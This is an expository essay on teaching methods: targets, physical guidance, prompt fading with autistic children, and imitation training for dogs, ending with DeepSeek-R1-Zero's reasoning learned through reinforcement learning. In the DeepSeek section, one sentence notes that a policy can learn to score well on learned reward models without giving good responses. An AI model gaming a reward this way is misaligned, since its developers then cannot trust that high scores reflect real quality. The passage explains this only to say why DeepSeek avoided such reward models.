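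In *Transportation to the Slaughterhouse* (2025), trainers used a yellow stick as a target to lead horses bound for slaughter to the loading ramp, then left them to climb the ramp on their own initiative. All of the horses learned to load themselves. However, food was waiting inside the truck, so the trainers had replaced the target with something closer to a lure for the last few steps.

### Monkeys that wait their turn

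Many laboratories and zoos also use a target to keep an animal in one place. *A protocol for training group-housed rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta) to cooperate* (Kemp, Thatcher and colleagues, 2017) describes training meant to let researchers show pictures to individual monkeys without removing them from their social groups. Rhesus macaques have a strict hierarchy and steal each other's treats, so every adult in the group had to learn to stay put while the trainer worked with the others.

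Each monkey got its own target, a durable dog toy clipped to the cage. If a monkey ignored the toy, the trainer put food on the clip or pushed the clip through the bars. Many monkeys reached out just to push it back, and the trainer rewarded that as a touch. The trainer then gradually required longer contact, up to 30 seconds. Training started with the breeding male, if there was one, and worked down the hierarchy, so the animals most likely to interfere had already learned to wait.

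Of 65 monkeys, 61 learned to stay at their targets for more than 30 seconds while the trainer attended to others. All nine males learned this in two sessions of 15 minutes. The 52 successful females took between one and 24 sessions, with an average of 7.4, or a little under two hours. High-ranking females averaged about an hour and a half and low-ranking ones about two and three-quarter hours. These times exclude three short sessions in which the monkeys got used to the trainers. Of the four females that failed, three gave birth during training, and the trainers gave up on the fourth because she was aggressive toward them.

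Some monkeys never touched the toy but reliably sat beside it, and Kemp and colleagues accepted this. For those monkeys, the toy mainly marked a place. Touching it helped teach most of the group to stay, but it evidently wasn't essential.

### The target or the food

Ferguson and Rosales-Ruiz showed that their program worked, but they can't show how much the target contributed. On the day each mare's trailer training began, the trainers put the target, a pot holder, in the trailer and also started giving her food for going in. During baseline, a mare got nothing for putting her front legs inside. Food for each small advance might have been enough without the target.

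Slater and Dymond's *Using Differential Reinforcement to Improve Equine Welfare* (2011) replicated the approach with four horses, again staggering the start of training. The replication makes the first result less likely to be a fluke, but it doesn't separate the effect of the target from that of the food. Dai and colleagues' *Positive Reinforcement-Based Training for Self-Loading of Meat Horses Reduces Loading Time* (2019) doesn't either, because it compared 18 target-trained horses with 14 that had no loading training.

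Hendriksen, Elmgreen and Ladewig (2011), in *Trailer-loading of horses*, randomly assigned 12 horses with severe loading problems either to training with a clicker, food and a target or to the traditional method, in which the trainer pulls the rope or taps with a whip and stops when the horse complies. Ten horses learned to load within 15 sessions, one fell ill, and one in the target group never went in. The target group showed much less discomfort, with an average score of about 3 per session against 13 in the other group. The paper reports a *p*-value below 0.0001 for that difference, but a rank test on 12 horses can't give a value below about 0.002, even if every horse in one group scored lower than every horse in the other. The analysis must have counted each session as a separate observation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The groups also differed in the use of rewards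 and the whip, so this study can't isolate the target's effect either.

A horse's history may matter more than the training method. *Positive, Negative Reinforcement in Horse Training Compared*, in The Horse, reports a study in which Kristina Hiney of the University of Wisconsin-River Falls found reward and pressure equally effective and equally stressful for young horses with little experience of being handled.

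Studies comparing a target with something other than pressure are small or indirect. Jønholt and colleagues guided three miniature pigs across an unfamiliar floor with a target stick and lured five others across with apple. All eight crossed within 22 seconds. All three target-trained pigs wagged their tails while crossing, compared with one of the lured pigs, but the target-trained pigs had also practiced on platforms and with injections, so they were more used to strange situations.

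The apparent advantage is larger with capuchin monkeys. In *Individualized Target Training Facilitated Transfer of Group Housed Capuchin Monkeys* (2021), Brando, Basom and colleagues taught ten monkeys to touch a colored shape in an average of 1.7 sessions and to follow it in another 2.1. All ten then followed it into a test cubicle without a mistake, and they were using a touch screen within four weeks. An earlier team, which rewarded its capuchins with food for entering and staying in the test enclosures, needed 16 weeks to get eight of nine monkeys working on a computer. But its monkeys had to learn to use a joystick, which is probably harder than touching a screen, and fighting split the group during the study. Brando and colleagues had also spent ten months beforehand leaving the cubicles open with food inside, and they don't count that time.

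A fair test would give two groups of problem loaders the same clicker, food and floor extension. Trainers would reward one group for touching a target and the other for any unprompted step into the trailer, and would include the time spent teaching the touch in the first group's total. The target would probably work better than waiting for unprompted steps with mares like these, which never put more than their front legs inside during baseline. For young horses that already wander halfway in, spending 75 minutes in a field teaching them to touch a pot holder might be unnecessary.

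## Moving the learner through the action by hand

A lure or a target works only if the learner moves toward it. With physical guidance the trainer moves the learner's body, so the right movement can happen on the first trial. But because the trainer produces most of the movement, the learner may have done nothing that a reward could strengthen. Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether animals can learn a movement this way.

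### Guided cats and dogs

In *Animal Intelligence* (1898), Thorndike described several tests with animals that had failed to get out of a particular latched box by themselves. In a typical trial he put a cat in the box, left it for two minutes, then reached in through the top and used its paw to pull down the loop that opened the door. The cat walked out and ate some fish. After every 10 or 15 of these trials he left the animal alone in the box, and if it hadn't escaped after 10 or 20 minutes he lifted it out unfed.

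He ran ten of these tests on five cats, three dogs and a chick, guiding the animals through the movement between 30 and 141 times. None of them learned it, although they all tried hard to get out when he left them alone.

Thorndike also tried the animals in boxes that were new to them and that they might be able to open unaided. Many learned to escape, but in all but one case they used a different movement from the one he had put them through. In one box, he used each cat's right paw to push the lower right side of a button that held the door shut. Four of the five cats ended up clawing at the top of the button, and the fifth pushed it with its nose. They also took as long to learn as cats that had no help.

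A third experiment compared cats that moved themselves with cats that Thorndike moved. He got three cats to walk into a box through the door and dropped three others in through a hole in the top. All six could then let themselves out and eat. The cats that had walked in started going back into the box on their own, on trials 18, 26 and 37. The cats he had dropped in never did, even after 50, 60 and 75 trials, but they may have stayed out because they disliked being dropped.

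Thorndike concluded that an animal can't learn an act unless it supplies the "impulse" itself, by which he meant the effort of making the movement. He asked several animal trainers how they would teach a horse to tap its hoof. Some thought that moving the horse's leg by hand could work, but all four who clearly described their own method would use a whip, a cane or a prick on the leg. Thorndike suspected that when a trainer did use a hand, the touch merely triggered the horse's reflex to lift its foot.

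Three decades later, two medical students in Warsaw, Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller, got the opposite result with dogs. They gave a signal, lifted the dog's leg and then fed it. After enough repetitions, the dog lifted its leg on its own at the signal. In 1928 they wrote to Pavlov that they had found a new type of conditioning. In Pavlov's experiments the dog got food whatever it did, but in theirs, as Wyrwicka explains in *Instrumental conditioned reflexes*, the food depended on a specific movement. Pavlov replied that the finding extended his theory but was not fundamentally different from his own kind of conditioning. When his laboratory repeated the experiment, the results were unclear.

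Konorski and Miller (1937) published a reply to Skinner's account of conditioning. Skinner credited them with the related finding that if a shock makes a dog flex its leg and food follows, the dog eventually flexes its leg without the shock. This version is easier to reconcile with Thorndike's view because a shocked dog contracts its own muscles.

When a person lifts a standing dog's leg, the dog has to shift its weight onto its other three legs, and it may well finish the lift itself. Dogs also often raise their paws without any training, whereas a cat has to aim to pull a loop at the back of a box. Timing could matter too, because Konorski and Miller's dogs ate right after the lift, but Thorndike's cats had to leave the box first. If a reward strengthens whatever the animal itself has just done, the fish the cats got as a reward would have strengthened walking out of an open door, and perhaps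 holding still while a person moved their paws. The animals in Thorndike's first tests had also already failed in the same boxes, so they had practiced movements that didn't work.

My best guess is that guidance teaches a movement to the extent that the learner joins in. Both sets of results fit this idea, though it isn't settled. Thorndike allowed for something close to it. He thought a trainer could speed up learning by holding a cat so that its own pawing was sure to hit the latch.

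### Ways to withdraw a guiding hand

Researchers have studied physical guidance most closely in teaching children and people with disabilities, particularly autistic children who speak little. A child who doesn't understand "point to it" and doesn't copy other people may at first respond only to physical guidance. The teacher then has to withdraw the help gradually, and there are three common ways to do this.

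In most-to-least prompting, the teacher starts with enough help to make the right response nearly certain and then reduces it in steps. The learner makes few mistakes and earns a reward on almost every trial, but the teacher may keep helping longer than necessary.

Least-to-most prompting reverses this order. The teacher first lets the learner try alone, then adds stronger help only when weaker help fails, much as the experimenters did when teaching pretend play. The learner has a chance to act independently on every trial but usually makes more mistakes, and a learner who does nothing always gets more help.

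Time delay changes when the help comes. At first the teacher prompts immediately, so the learner has no time to go wrong. On later trials the teacher waits before prompting, which lets the learner act first. The wait then either stays the same, for example 15 seconds (constant delay), or keeps growing (progressive delay). The therapists in *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior* started at zero, went to one second, and then multiplied the delay by 1.5 and rounded it each time, which gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 18 seconds. A learner who acts during the wait gets the reward sooner, which favors acting without help, though only slightly when the delay is short.

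### Teaching children to point

In *Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism*, Barall and Shillingsburg (2026) used most-to-least prompting to teach 12 autistic children, aged 3 to 11, to ask for things by pointing. Most children start pointing at nearby objects between about 9 and 13 months of age.

Before training, an adult repeatedly showed each child three items, one that the child wanted and two dull ones such as office supplies. If the child pointed within five seconds, the adult handed over the item. The child got nothing for reaching for it or pulling the adult's hand toward it. The adult was effectively trying to capture pointing, but 10 of the 12 children never pointed.

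During training, the adult waited for the child to show interest in an item, for instance by reaching for it, then presented the three items and immediately prompted the child to point. Ten children needed a full physical prompt at first. The adult put a hand over the child's, separated the index finger from the others and lifted the child's arm toward the item. The other two children could start by copying a demonstration.

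The adults then faded the physical prompt in four steps:

- guiding only the wrist, arm or elbow, or tapping the shoulder
- demonstrating a point while lightly guiding the child's arm
- demonstrating a point without touching the child
- giving no help.

The adults didn't follow a fixed timetable for reducing their help. When an adult felt a child start to extend the finger, the adult could help less on the next trial. The child got the item for 30 to 60 seconds with or without help, but may have received it slightly sooner after pointing unaided.

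Nine children learned to point without help on every trial in three consecutive five-trial sessions. The two who started with a demonstration needed 12 and 13 sessions. The other seven, who started with full physical guidance, needed 21 to 51, with an average of 36, or roughly three to six hours of training. The children who could copy a demonstration were already more capable in a relevant way, and one had even pointed on some trials before training, so the difference doesn't show that physical guidance is slower.

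All three children who failed to learn had started with full physical guidance. Two reached the limit of 50 sessions. The clinicians stopped working with the third after 47 sessions, and she hadn't pointed in the last 12. The limit was somewhat arbitrary, since one of the successful children needed 51. Scores on a test of language and social skills didn't predict who would succeed. The child with the lowest score learned in 35 sessions, and the child with the second-highest score never learned.

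The nine who succeeded then pointed at items up to 1.83 meters away without further training, although one took three sessions to do so reliably at 1.22 meters. Nobody had guided their hands at those distances, so they had learned more than a fixed movement of touching a toy. Four weeks later, eight still pointed on at least 80% of trials at every distance, sometimes on a second attempt. The ninth had dropped to 60% for nearby items and 20–40% for distant ones.

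These results are evidence against the view that guided movements teach nothing, but they are compatible with Thorndike's exception. The child had usually tried to get the item before the adult took hold, so the adult was changing a movement the child already wanted to make. Fading also required the child to do more. When the adult's hand was only on the elbow, the child had to extend the finger. The full physical prompt may have mattered mainly because it led to those later trials, in which the child made part of the movement.

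The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how the children would have done with a different kind of prompt. The children began at different times, and Barall and Shillingsburg acknowledge that the data may be only a series of separate before-and-after comparisons, which are weaker evidence than the staggered design used with the horses. The children were also getting about three and a half hours of therapy on most weekdays. Still, earlier therapy had not taught them to point consistently, and it would be quite a coincidence if nine of them started to during this training for unrelated reasons.

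### Learners who wait for the prompt

A learner who gets the same reward with or without help has little reason to stop waiting for help. *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions* reports that highly structured teaching, in which an adult drills one small skill at a time, sometimes left autistic children too dependent on prompts. Teaching during play and daily routines reduced this problem in some studies, but when the paper was published in 2015, no randomized trial had directly compared the two approaches.

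*Addressing Prompt Dependency* follows one learner, Scarlett, the girl in the earlier example whose finger a therapist guided to a button. She was an autistic 16-year-old with very little speech, and she injured herself when people took her toys away, partly because self-injury had got the toys back before. Therapists wanted her to press "Toys, please" on a tablet instead. After removing the toys, a therapist said "Toys, please" and pointed to the button, at first immediately and then after longer and longer delays.

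Scarlett rarely injured herself during this training, and she sometimes pressed the button before the prompt. But as the delays grew she pressed it less often, and she stopped once the prompt was removed. The therapists went back to an 18-second delay and tried again, with the same result. In the last eight sessions she never pressed the button unprompted. She had come to depend on a spoken word and a pointing finger, so prompt dependence isn't limited to physical guidance.

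This risk may be especially high when the aim is to replace self-injury. *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands* (Dawson, Zangrillo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 studies of teaching people to make requests, found that programs meant to replace problem behavior typically taught a single response to suppress that behavior quickly. A therapist who needs quick results has good reason to prompt early, but a learner who is always prompted early gets little practice at starting alone.

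The therapists next compared four procedures, alternating them in random order over five-minute sessions. They wore a different-colored shirt for each procedure to help Scarlett tell the procedures apart. Every press still got the toys back.

| Procedure | Unprompted presses per minute | Prompted presses per minute | Self-injury per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No prompt at all | 0.3 | none | 1.4 |
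| Spoken prompt after 15 seconds; extra attention for pressing without it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Physical guidance after 15 seconds | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Spoken prompt after 15 seconds, shortened from session to session | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The therapists shortened the prompt from "Press the button" to "Press the b", then "Press", then "P", and finally said nothing. If Scarlett didn't press the button unprompted in the silent session, they started again with the full sentence.

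Physical guidance and extra attention had the highest averages, but these are weak evidence of which procedure worked. In the second half of the comparison, unprompted presses increased even in the sessions without prompts, where there had been none. They rose sharply at session 47 with physical guidance and at session 48 with no prompts. The simplest explanation is that Scarlett learned to press the button by herself under one or more of the procedures and then pressed it under the others too. The researchers recognize this possibility and say that alternating procedures may have been a poor design when all of them taught the same response.

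The therapists then stopped prompting. In all but a few sessions, Scarlett pressed the button often and seldom injured herself. When they briefly went back to giving her the toys for self-injury, she did both at a high rate. When they stopped giving her toys for self-injury again, it fell to zero and she kept pressing the button. The combination of procedures therefore restored independent responding, but during the comparison Scarlett injured herself about once a minute on average, after almost never doing so in the original training.

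The best procedure probably varies between learners. *Addressing Prompt Dependency* cites a comparison by Gorgan and Kodak in which waiting without a prompt worked best for one person and giving a better reward for unprompted responses worked best for another. For a third, waiting worked as well as fading the spoken prompt.

### Pressure and its release

The researchers had a specific reason to think that physical guidance would help Scarlett. An earlier assessment suggested that she also injured herself to escape social contact, so she might press the button within 15 seconds to avoid being touched. If that is why she did it, the guiding hand worked as a mild threat. (It would also make therapist attention an odd choice of bonus, which is another reason to doubt that the procedures worked separately.)

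When an owner pushes a dog's rump down and gives it a biscuit, the dog gets food for sitting, but it also gets relief when the pushing stops. Behaviorists call this relief negative reinforcement, where "negative" means that something unpleasant goes away. Either consequence could make sitting more frequent. A dog that sits to end the pressure may learn the behavior well, but critics object on welfare grounds that it has learned to avoid something its owner does.

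*Effects of 2 training methods on stress-related behaviors of the dog* (Deldalle and Gaunet, 2014) compared two French dog schools. At one, owners taught beginners to sit by pulling the leash upward and pressing on the dog's backside until it sat. At the other, owners lured the dog with food. Deldalle watched 26 dogs from the first school and 24 from the second in advanced classes, after they had all learned the command.

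When their owners told them to sit, 12 of the 26 dogs from the pressure school lowered their posture, compared with two of the 24 from the food school. More of them also yawned and licked their mouths, which can be signs of stress. Ten looked at their owners, compared with 21 from the food school. By this stage no owner at either school was pressing on a dog or holding the leash tight, although eight at the pressure school and two at the food school jerked the leash. Deldalle and Gaunet suggest that the command itself had become unpleasant because the dogs associated it with the earlier training.

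That explanation is plausible, but the study was small. It compared only one school per method, and owners chose their school, so any other difference between the schools or their customers could have affected the results. Deldalle selected the schools, knew which method each used, and recorded only one sit per dog. Ten owners at the food school still gave their dogs food for sitting, which could alone explain why those dogs looked at their owners. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the hand on the dog's backside from that of the pull on its neck.

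*Does training method matter?* partly addresses this problem by studying 92 dogs from seven schools, which makes it less likely that one unusual school explains the result. Three schools relied on rewards, and four used unpleasant methods to varying degrees. The study combined video of training sessions with measurements of cortisol, a stress hormone, in the dogs' saliva, and concluded that the unpleasant methods harmed welfare. But it groups together a range of unpleasant methods, so it doesn't show how much harm comes from gently pushing a dog into a sit.

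Barall and Shillingsburg checked whether the children they taught were willing to take part. All 12 agreed to start every session, and only one withdrew, during a single session. This is reassuring, especially because the adults ended a session if a child left and didn't want to return after a break. However, children counted as willing if they came to the activity and stayed within 1.83 meters of it, so a child who disliked having an adult move their hand but badly wanted the toy would also have counted as willing.

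## Showing a dog or a child an action to copy

A trainer who demonstrates an action doesn't have to touch the learner, but the learner has to turn what it sees into its own movement. Only two of the 12 autistic children learning to point could start from a demonstration. Dogs without special training may also get little from one. In Mersmann (2011), watching a skilled demonstrator didn't help such dogs solve a problem, whether the demonstrator was a stranger, the dog's owner or another dog.

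That result came after controls for simpler effects of watching, such as stimulus enhancement. A dog that sees a person handle a box becomes more interested in the box and paws at it. It may then open the box by chance, in which case the demonstration has helped without the dog copying anything.

The "Do as I Do" method first teaches the learner to copy, then uses demonstrations to teach new actions. Fugazza and Miklósi's *The ‘Do as I Do’ as a new method for studying imitation* traces it to work published in 1952 with a chimpanzee raised in a human home. Topál and colleagues first tried it with a dog in 2006. *Multimodal imitative learning and synchrony in cetaceans* reports that researchers have also used it with cats, dolphins, orcas and belugas. Claudia Fugazza, who studies animal behavior at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, turned "Do as I Do" into a training method for pet owners.

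### Teaching a dog to match

To learn imitation by the method in Whole Dog Journal's *Train Your Dog Using Imitation*, a dog must already know spoken cues for at least three actions besides sitting. The owner tells the dog to stay and watch, performs one of these actions, such as turning in a circle, and says "Do it!" The dog doesn't know what those words mean at first, so the owner can add the familiar cue. The dog turns and gets a treat. After enough repetitions, it starts to turn before it hears the familiar cue, and the owner can drop that cue, much as a trainer drops the hand gesture after teaching "sit".

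The owner has to keep switching among the three actions so that the dog must watch to find out which one will earn the treat. If the correct response to "Do it!" were always a turn, the dog could ignore the demonstration.

Whole Dog Journal's *Highlights from “Do As I Do” Dog Videos* divides the training into three phases. The dog learns the copying rule with three known actions, extends it to other known actions, and then uses it to learn new ones. In *Do as I … Did! Long-term memory of imitative actions in dogs*, Fugazza, Pogány and Miklosi (2015) required each dog to pass an exam before they tested it on new actions. An unfamiliar person demonstrated six familiar actions in random order over ten trials, and the dog had to match at least eight. A dog choosing at random among the six would pass about once in 50,000 attempts.

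Even so, a dog could pass without having learned to copy in general. It might have learned six separate signals, such as turning when a person turns, and not know how to respond to a seventh action. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* gives some reason to worry about this, noting that dogs trained this way tend to fall back on their training actions in novel situations. Only tests with new actions can show whether a dog has learned the general rule.

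### Demonstration against shaping

Fugazza and Ádám Miklósi first compared the method with shaping in 2014. They measured how long owners took to get a dog to perform an action for the first time, with a limit of 15 minutes. Demonstration was faster for complex tasks, such as closing a drawer, or opening a locker and picking up an item inside. They found no significant difference for simple tasks, such as knocking over a bottle or ringing a bell.

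This pattern is what we would expect from how often dogs do each action by chance. A dog that sniffs around a bottle will probably knock it over within a few minutes, so an owner who is shaping soon has something to reward, but few dogs will open a locker and take something out of it by accident.

Fugazza and Miklósi recruited 38 dog-owner pairs in Italy and Spain for a second comparison, reported in *Social learning in dog training* (2015). Twenty pairs had passed an exam in Do as I Do. The other 18 owners were professional trainers who used shaping with a clicker. Each owner had 30 minutes to teach an action that the dog had never learned, and the dog had to perform it five times in a row. One action was pushing open a cabinet's sliding door, which stood five centimeters ajar. The other was jumping in the air, which meant raising at least the front paws from a standing position.

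The owners using Do as I Do demonstrated the action and said "Do it!" as often as they needed to, while the others used free shaping. Owners who succeeded with the second of their two actions then had ten minutes to teach the dog a new word for it. A day later, each owner said the word with eyes closed, first in a new place and then in the original one.

| Result | Do as I Do | Shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
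| Opened the door five times in a row | 19 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Jumped five times in a row | 14 of 20 | 7 of 18 |
| Responded to the word next day, new place | 11 of 14 | 1 of 11 |
| Responded to the word next day, same place | 14 of 14 | 8 of 11 |

The difference was statistically significant for the door (*p* = 0.04) but not for the jump (*p* = 0.10). Among pairs that succeeded, those using Do as I Do were significantly faster at both actions. If anything, the reported times understate their advantage. Timing for shaping began only at the first click, which left out any wait for a behavior to reward, and the averages excluded failures, which were more common with shaping.

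However, the recorded times also didn't include teaching the dogs to copy, a preliminary step like the 75 minutes the mares spent learning to touch a pot holder before they went near the trailer. An owner who wants to teach one trick would probably do better to shape it, but one who wants to teach twenty might save time by teaching the dog to copy first.

The owners had also chosen their methods long before the study, so the two groups of dogs may have differed in other ways. The slower group is unlikely to have lacked skill, since its trainers were professionals. But Fugazza created the dog-training version of the method and has published a book and a DVD about it, so an independent replication would be valuable. The comparison didn't test luring or targeting. A trainer who stuck a familiar target on the edge of the sliding door might well have matched the demonstrators.

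### Remembering the word

The largest difference in the table is in the new place, where 11 of 14 dogs responded to the word after Do as I Do and only one of 11 after shaping. The difference would still be large if the count included two dogs that learned to jump by copying but never learned to jump when they heard the word. Fugazza and Miklósi think watching the owner gives the dog a mental representation of the action, which helps it remember the action when the surroundings change.

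I don't think the result isolates the effect of the demonstration, though, because the two groups also introduced the word differently. Owners using Do as I Do demonstrated the action, said the new word, and added "Do it!" only if the dog didn't move. The new word came before an established cue, the order that works well for teaching "sit". Owners in the shaping group first said the word while the dog was performing the action, when the dog had little need to listen, and only later said it between repetitions. Their dogs might have learned mainly that the action earned rewards in that place. A fair test would have both groups introduce the word the same way.

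The two dogs that jumped only after their owners jumped showed a form of prompt dependence, and they may not have been copying. Most dogs jump sometimes, and seeing a person jump may trigger a jump, much as one person's yawn can set off another's. Researchers call this response facilitation. It can help a trainer get a first instance quickly, but it works only for actions the learner already performs.

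Demonstrations of unfamiliar body movements have been less successful. Fugazza and Miklósi's review describes a 2009 experiment by Huber and colleagues that found no evidence that a dog could match "exotic" movements, which it was physically able to make but probably never had. A person also can't demonstrate actions that require a body part people don't have, such as wagging a tail. Dogs also have trouble reproducing the order of a sequence unless it leads to a clear goal.

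### Children who did not imitate

The clearest evidence that training can produce copying comes from children. Baer, Peterson and Sherman (1967), in *The development of imitation by reinforcing behavioral similarity to a model*, worked with children with intellectual disabilities who did not spontaneously imitate speech or movements. Demonstrating an action to these children was not enough to get them to do it for the first time.

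The researchers began with physical guidance. An experimenter demonstrated a simple action, such as raising an arm, then moved the child's arm through the same action and gave the child food. On later trials the experimenter helped less and less, until the child raised the arm without help after seeing the demonstration. The researchers taught a series of actions this way, and the child got food only for matching the action just shown.

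As the series went on, the children became much more likely to copy a new demonstration before any training on that action. Baer and colleagues then added some demonstrations that they never rewarded with food. The children kept copying these as long as copying other actions still earned food. When the researchers stopped rewarding imitation altogether, the children copied less of everything, including the actions that had never earned food.

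Rewarding the child a few dozen times for copying had strengthened copying itself, along with the particular movements. An adult could now show the child a new action and get it on the first try, even if the child would almost never have done it otherwise. Behavior analysts call this generalized imitation. The child still had to be physically able to do the action, since watching someone juggle doesn't give a child the coordination to juggle.

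It is less clear why the children kept copying actions that earned them no food. Matching an adult may have become rewarding in itself after so many matches had led to food. Or the children may not have worked out which demonstrations led to food, because the same adult gave them all in the same way. Either explanation fits the decline in copying after the food stopped. In both cases, a trainer can leave most new imitations unrewarded for a while, provided that imitation is still rewarded often enough.

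A demonstration, then, evokes an action only in a learner that can already copy, and someone may have to teach the copying first. (Supervised fine-tuning of a language model has no such requirement, because the software raises the probability of the example text directly.)

Dogs may need less teaching than these children did. *Conspecific observational learning by adult dogs in a training context* reports that adult dogs that had seen another dog demonstrate an action were more likely to perform it than dogs in a control group. Vet Candy's *Puppies match human actions, while kittens …not so much…* describes research in which puppies tended to match people's actions without getting food for it. These findings suggest that many dogs have some tendency to copy, although it was too weak to help with Mersmann's problem.

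If so, Do as I Do may mainly teach a dog when to copy. In their review, Fugazza and Miklósi make a similar point about an experiment in which dogs failed to copy familiar movements after watching a person reward another dog for them. The dogs may not have realized that anyone wanted them to copy. The children's training could also have worked partly in this way, but the children had shown no imitation beforehand, so the training more likely built the ability itself.

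### The movement or the result

A dog that pushes a door open after watching its owner do so might have copied the movement, which psychologists call imitation. Or it might have learned only that the door can open and found its own way to open it, which they call emulation. The sliding-door experiment can't distinguish the two, because a dog could succeed with either its muzzle or a paw.

The standard way to separate the two is to demonstrate one of two actions on the same object and see which one the learner performs. Fugazza, Pogány and Miklosi did this with 24 trained dogs and four objects. For example, the owner swung a hanging lid with either a hand or the nose, and to match, the dog had to use a front paw or its nose. The dogs performed one of the two actions in 76 of 95 tests, and in 74 of those 76 it was the one the owner had shown. In the other 19 tests, they did something else or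 nothing.

Half of the dogs waited between one and 24 hours before hearing "Do it!" and did about as well as the dogs that could respond immediately. This is strong evidence against response facilitation, in which seeing a jump or a nose touch merely triggers the same action, because that effect should occur within moments.

It is weaker evidence that the dogs copied movements. For three of the four objects, the two actions also had different results. A dog that walks around a helmet ends up somewhere different from a dog that touches it, so it could match the result without attending to how the owner moved. The two actions had the same result only for the lid, and 17 of the 24 dogs saw the owner use the nose, which a dog might well have done anyway. Fugazza and Miklósi's review describes a better test, in which the same dogs saw different actions on the same object and successfully changed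 what they did from trial to trial to match.

Dogs seem able to copy either a movement or its result, depending on whether they can see a goal. *Social Learning of Goal-Directed Actions in Dogs (Canis familiaris)* (Fugazza, Petró and colleagues, 2019) compared demonstrations with and without an obvious goal. According to Eötvös Loránd University's summary of the results, *Dogs try to make sense of what we expect from them* (2018), the dogs copied the body movement when there was no goal. When there was one, they tended to reach it in their own way.

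In *Watched or not*, six of 13 dogs with some training history copied their caregiver's action even though it was irrelevant to getting the reward.

For most household tasks, emulation is good enough, because an owner who wants a drawer closed rarely cares whether the dog uses its nose or a paw. It becomes a problem when the form of the movement matters. If an owner presses a light switch with a hand and wants the dog to use a paw, the dog may recognize that the goal is to turn on the light and do it with its nose. The owner then has to withhold the treat until a paw touches the switch, which could mean shaping the action after all.

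## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, without and with demonstrations

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models built on the same base model. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. For R1, it first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked examples, made largely from R1-Zero's output. R1-Zero reasoned well without this cold start, so R1's success does not show that a model needs one before it can learn to reason.

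### Training R1-Zero by reward alone

Both models began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A base model has not yet had training in answering questions or following instructions, so it continues whatever text it receives.

During training, DeepSeek put each question in a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks through a problem and then gives the answer, with markers around each part. The template was a prompt both as input text and as a cue that made the model more likely to write out some working before answering. It included no instructions to check the work or use a particular method, because DeepSeek wanted to see which methods the model would develop on its own.

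DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for using the right layout. For programming problems, software ran the model's code against tests. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, which estimate how good a response is, because a policy can learn to score well on them without giving good responses. It also left proofs out of its mathematics problems because proofs are hard to check.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 problems started at 15.6%. The first preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, reports that training raised this to 71.0%. The *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025),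 reports 77.9%, as does the revised preprint. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches. Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again.

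For the supplement to the *Nature* article, three experts chose a list of reflective words, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait". DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses contained five to seven times as many of these words at the end of training as at the start. The base model must therefore already have been using some of them, which gave the reward something to strengthen. But the count could have risen partly because responses got longer, so it doesn't show that reflection took up a larger share of the text.

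### Why the first successes came easily

A starting accuracy of 15.6% is well above GRPO's "dead zone". If every problem had that success rate, about 93% of groups of 16 would contain at least one correct answer. The real share would have been lower, because some AIME problems are much harder than others. On MATH, an easier set of contest problems, R1-Zero solved about 55% of the hardest level near the start of training and about 90% by the end.

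DeepSeek's explanation is that the base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions, so it could write plausible attempts and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Pretraining works much like SFT, so the many worked solutions on web pages were a kind of demonstration, even though R1-Zero was given no dedicated set.

Some of those web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately, but the base model may have learned from them indirectly. A skeptic could argue that R1-Zero merely recovered a style of reasoning its base model had copied from OpenAI's models.

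DeepSeek tested whether a model needs to have seen another reasoning model's transcripts. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model of this kind. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need such transcripts. It doesn't show that a model could learn without ordinary worked solutions, which a mathematics model would have seen in large numbers.

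The base model still has to be capable enough for this training to work. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters consistently failed to improve on AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. DeepSeek then got large gains with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and it recommends using large models. In *Lecture 5* of a course, Lambert, one of the developers of the open model Olmo 3, reports that several sources hold a similar view, which is that reinforcement learning for reasoning became practical only with base models from about 2024 onward.

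Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B was as small as one of the models that failed. Pretraining text probably matters too. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested this more directly in *RL Excursions during Pre-training* by training a language model from scratch and saving copies along the way. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning, SFT, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone worked on very early copies and often matched the two-stage sequence. On harder problems, choosing pretraining text to suit the task helped more than using a larger model.

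According to the researchers' post about the work, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), both kinds of training used the same set of mathematics questions. SFT used the solutions that came with the questions, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts and checked only the final answers. This makes the comparison cleaner than DeepSeek's, in which the two models differed in many other ways.

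### What the reward left out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. Its base model had learned mainly from text in those two languages. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so switching languages partway through a solution didn't lower it. After its reasoning, R1-Zero typically gave only the final answer, without a summary that a reader could follow.

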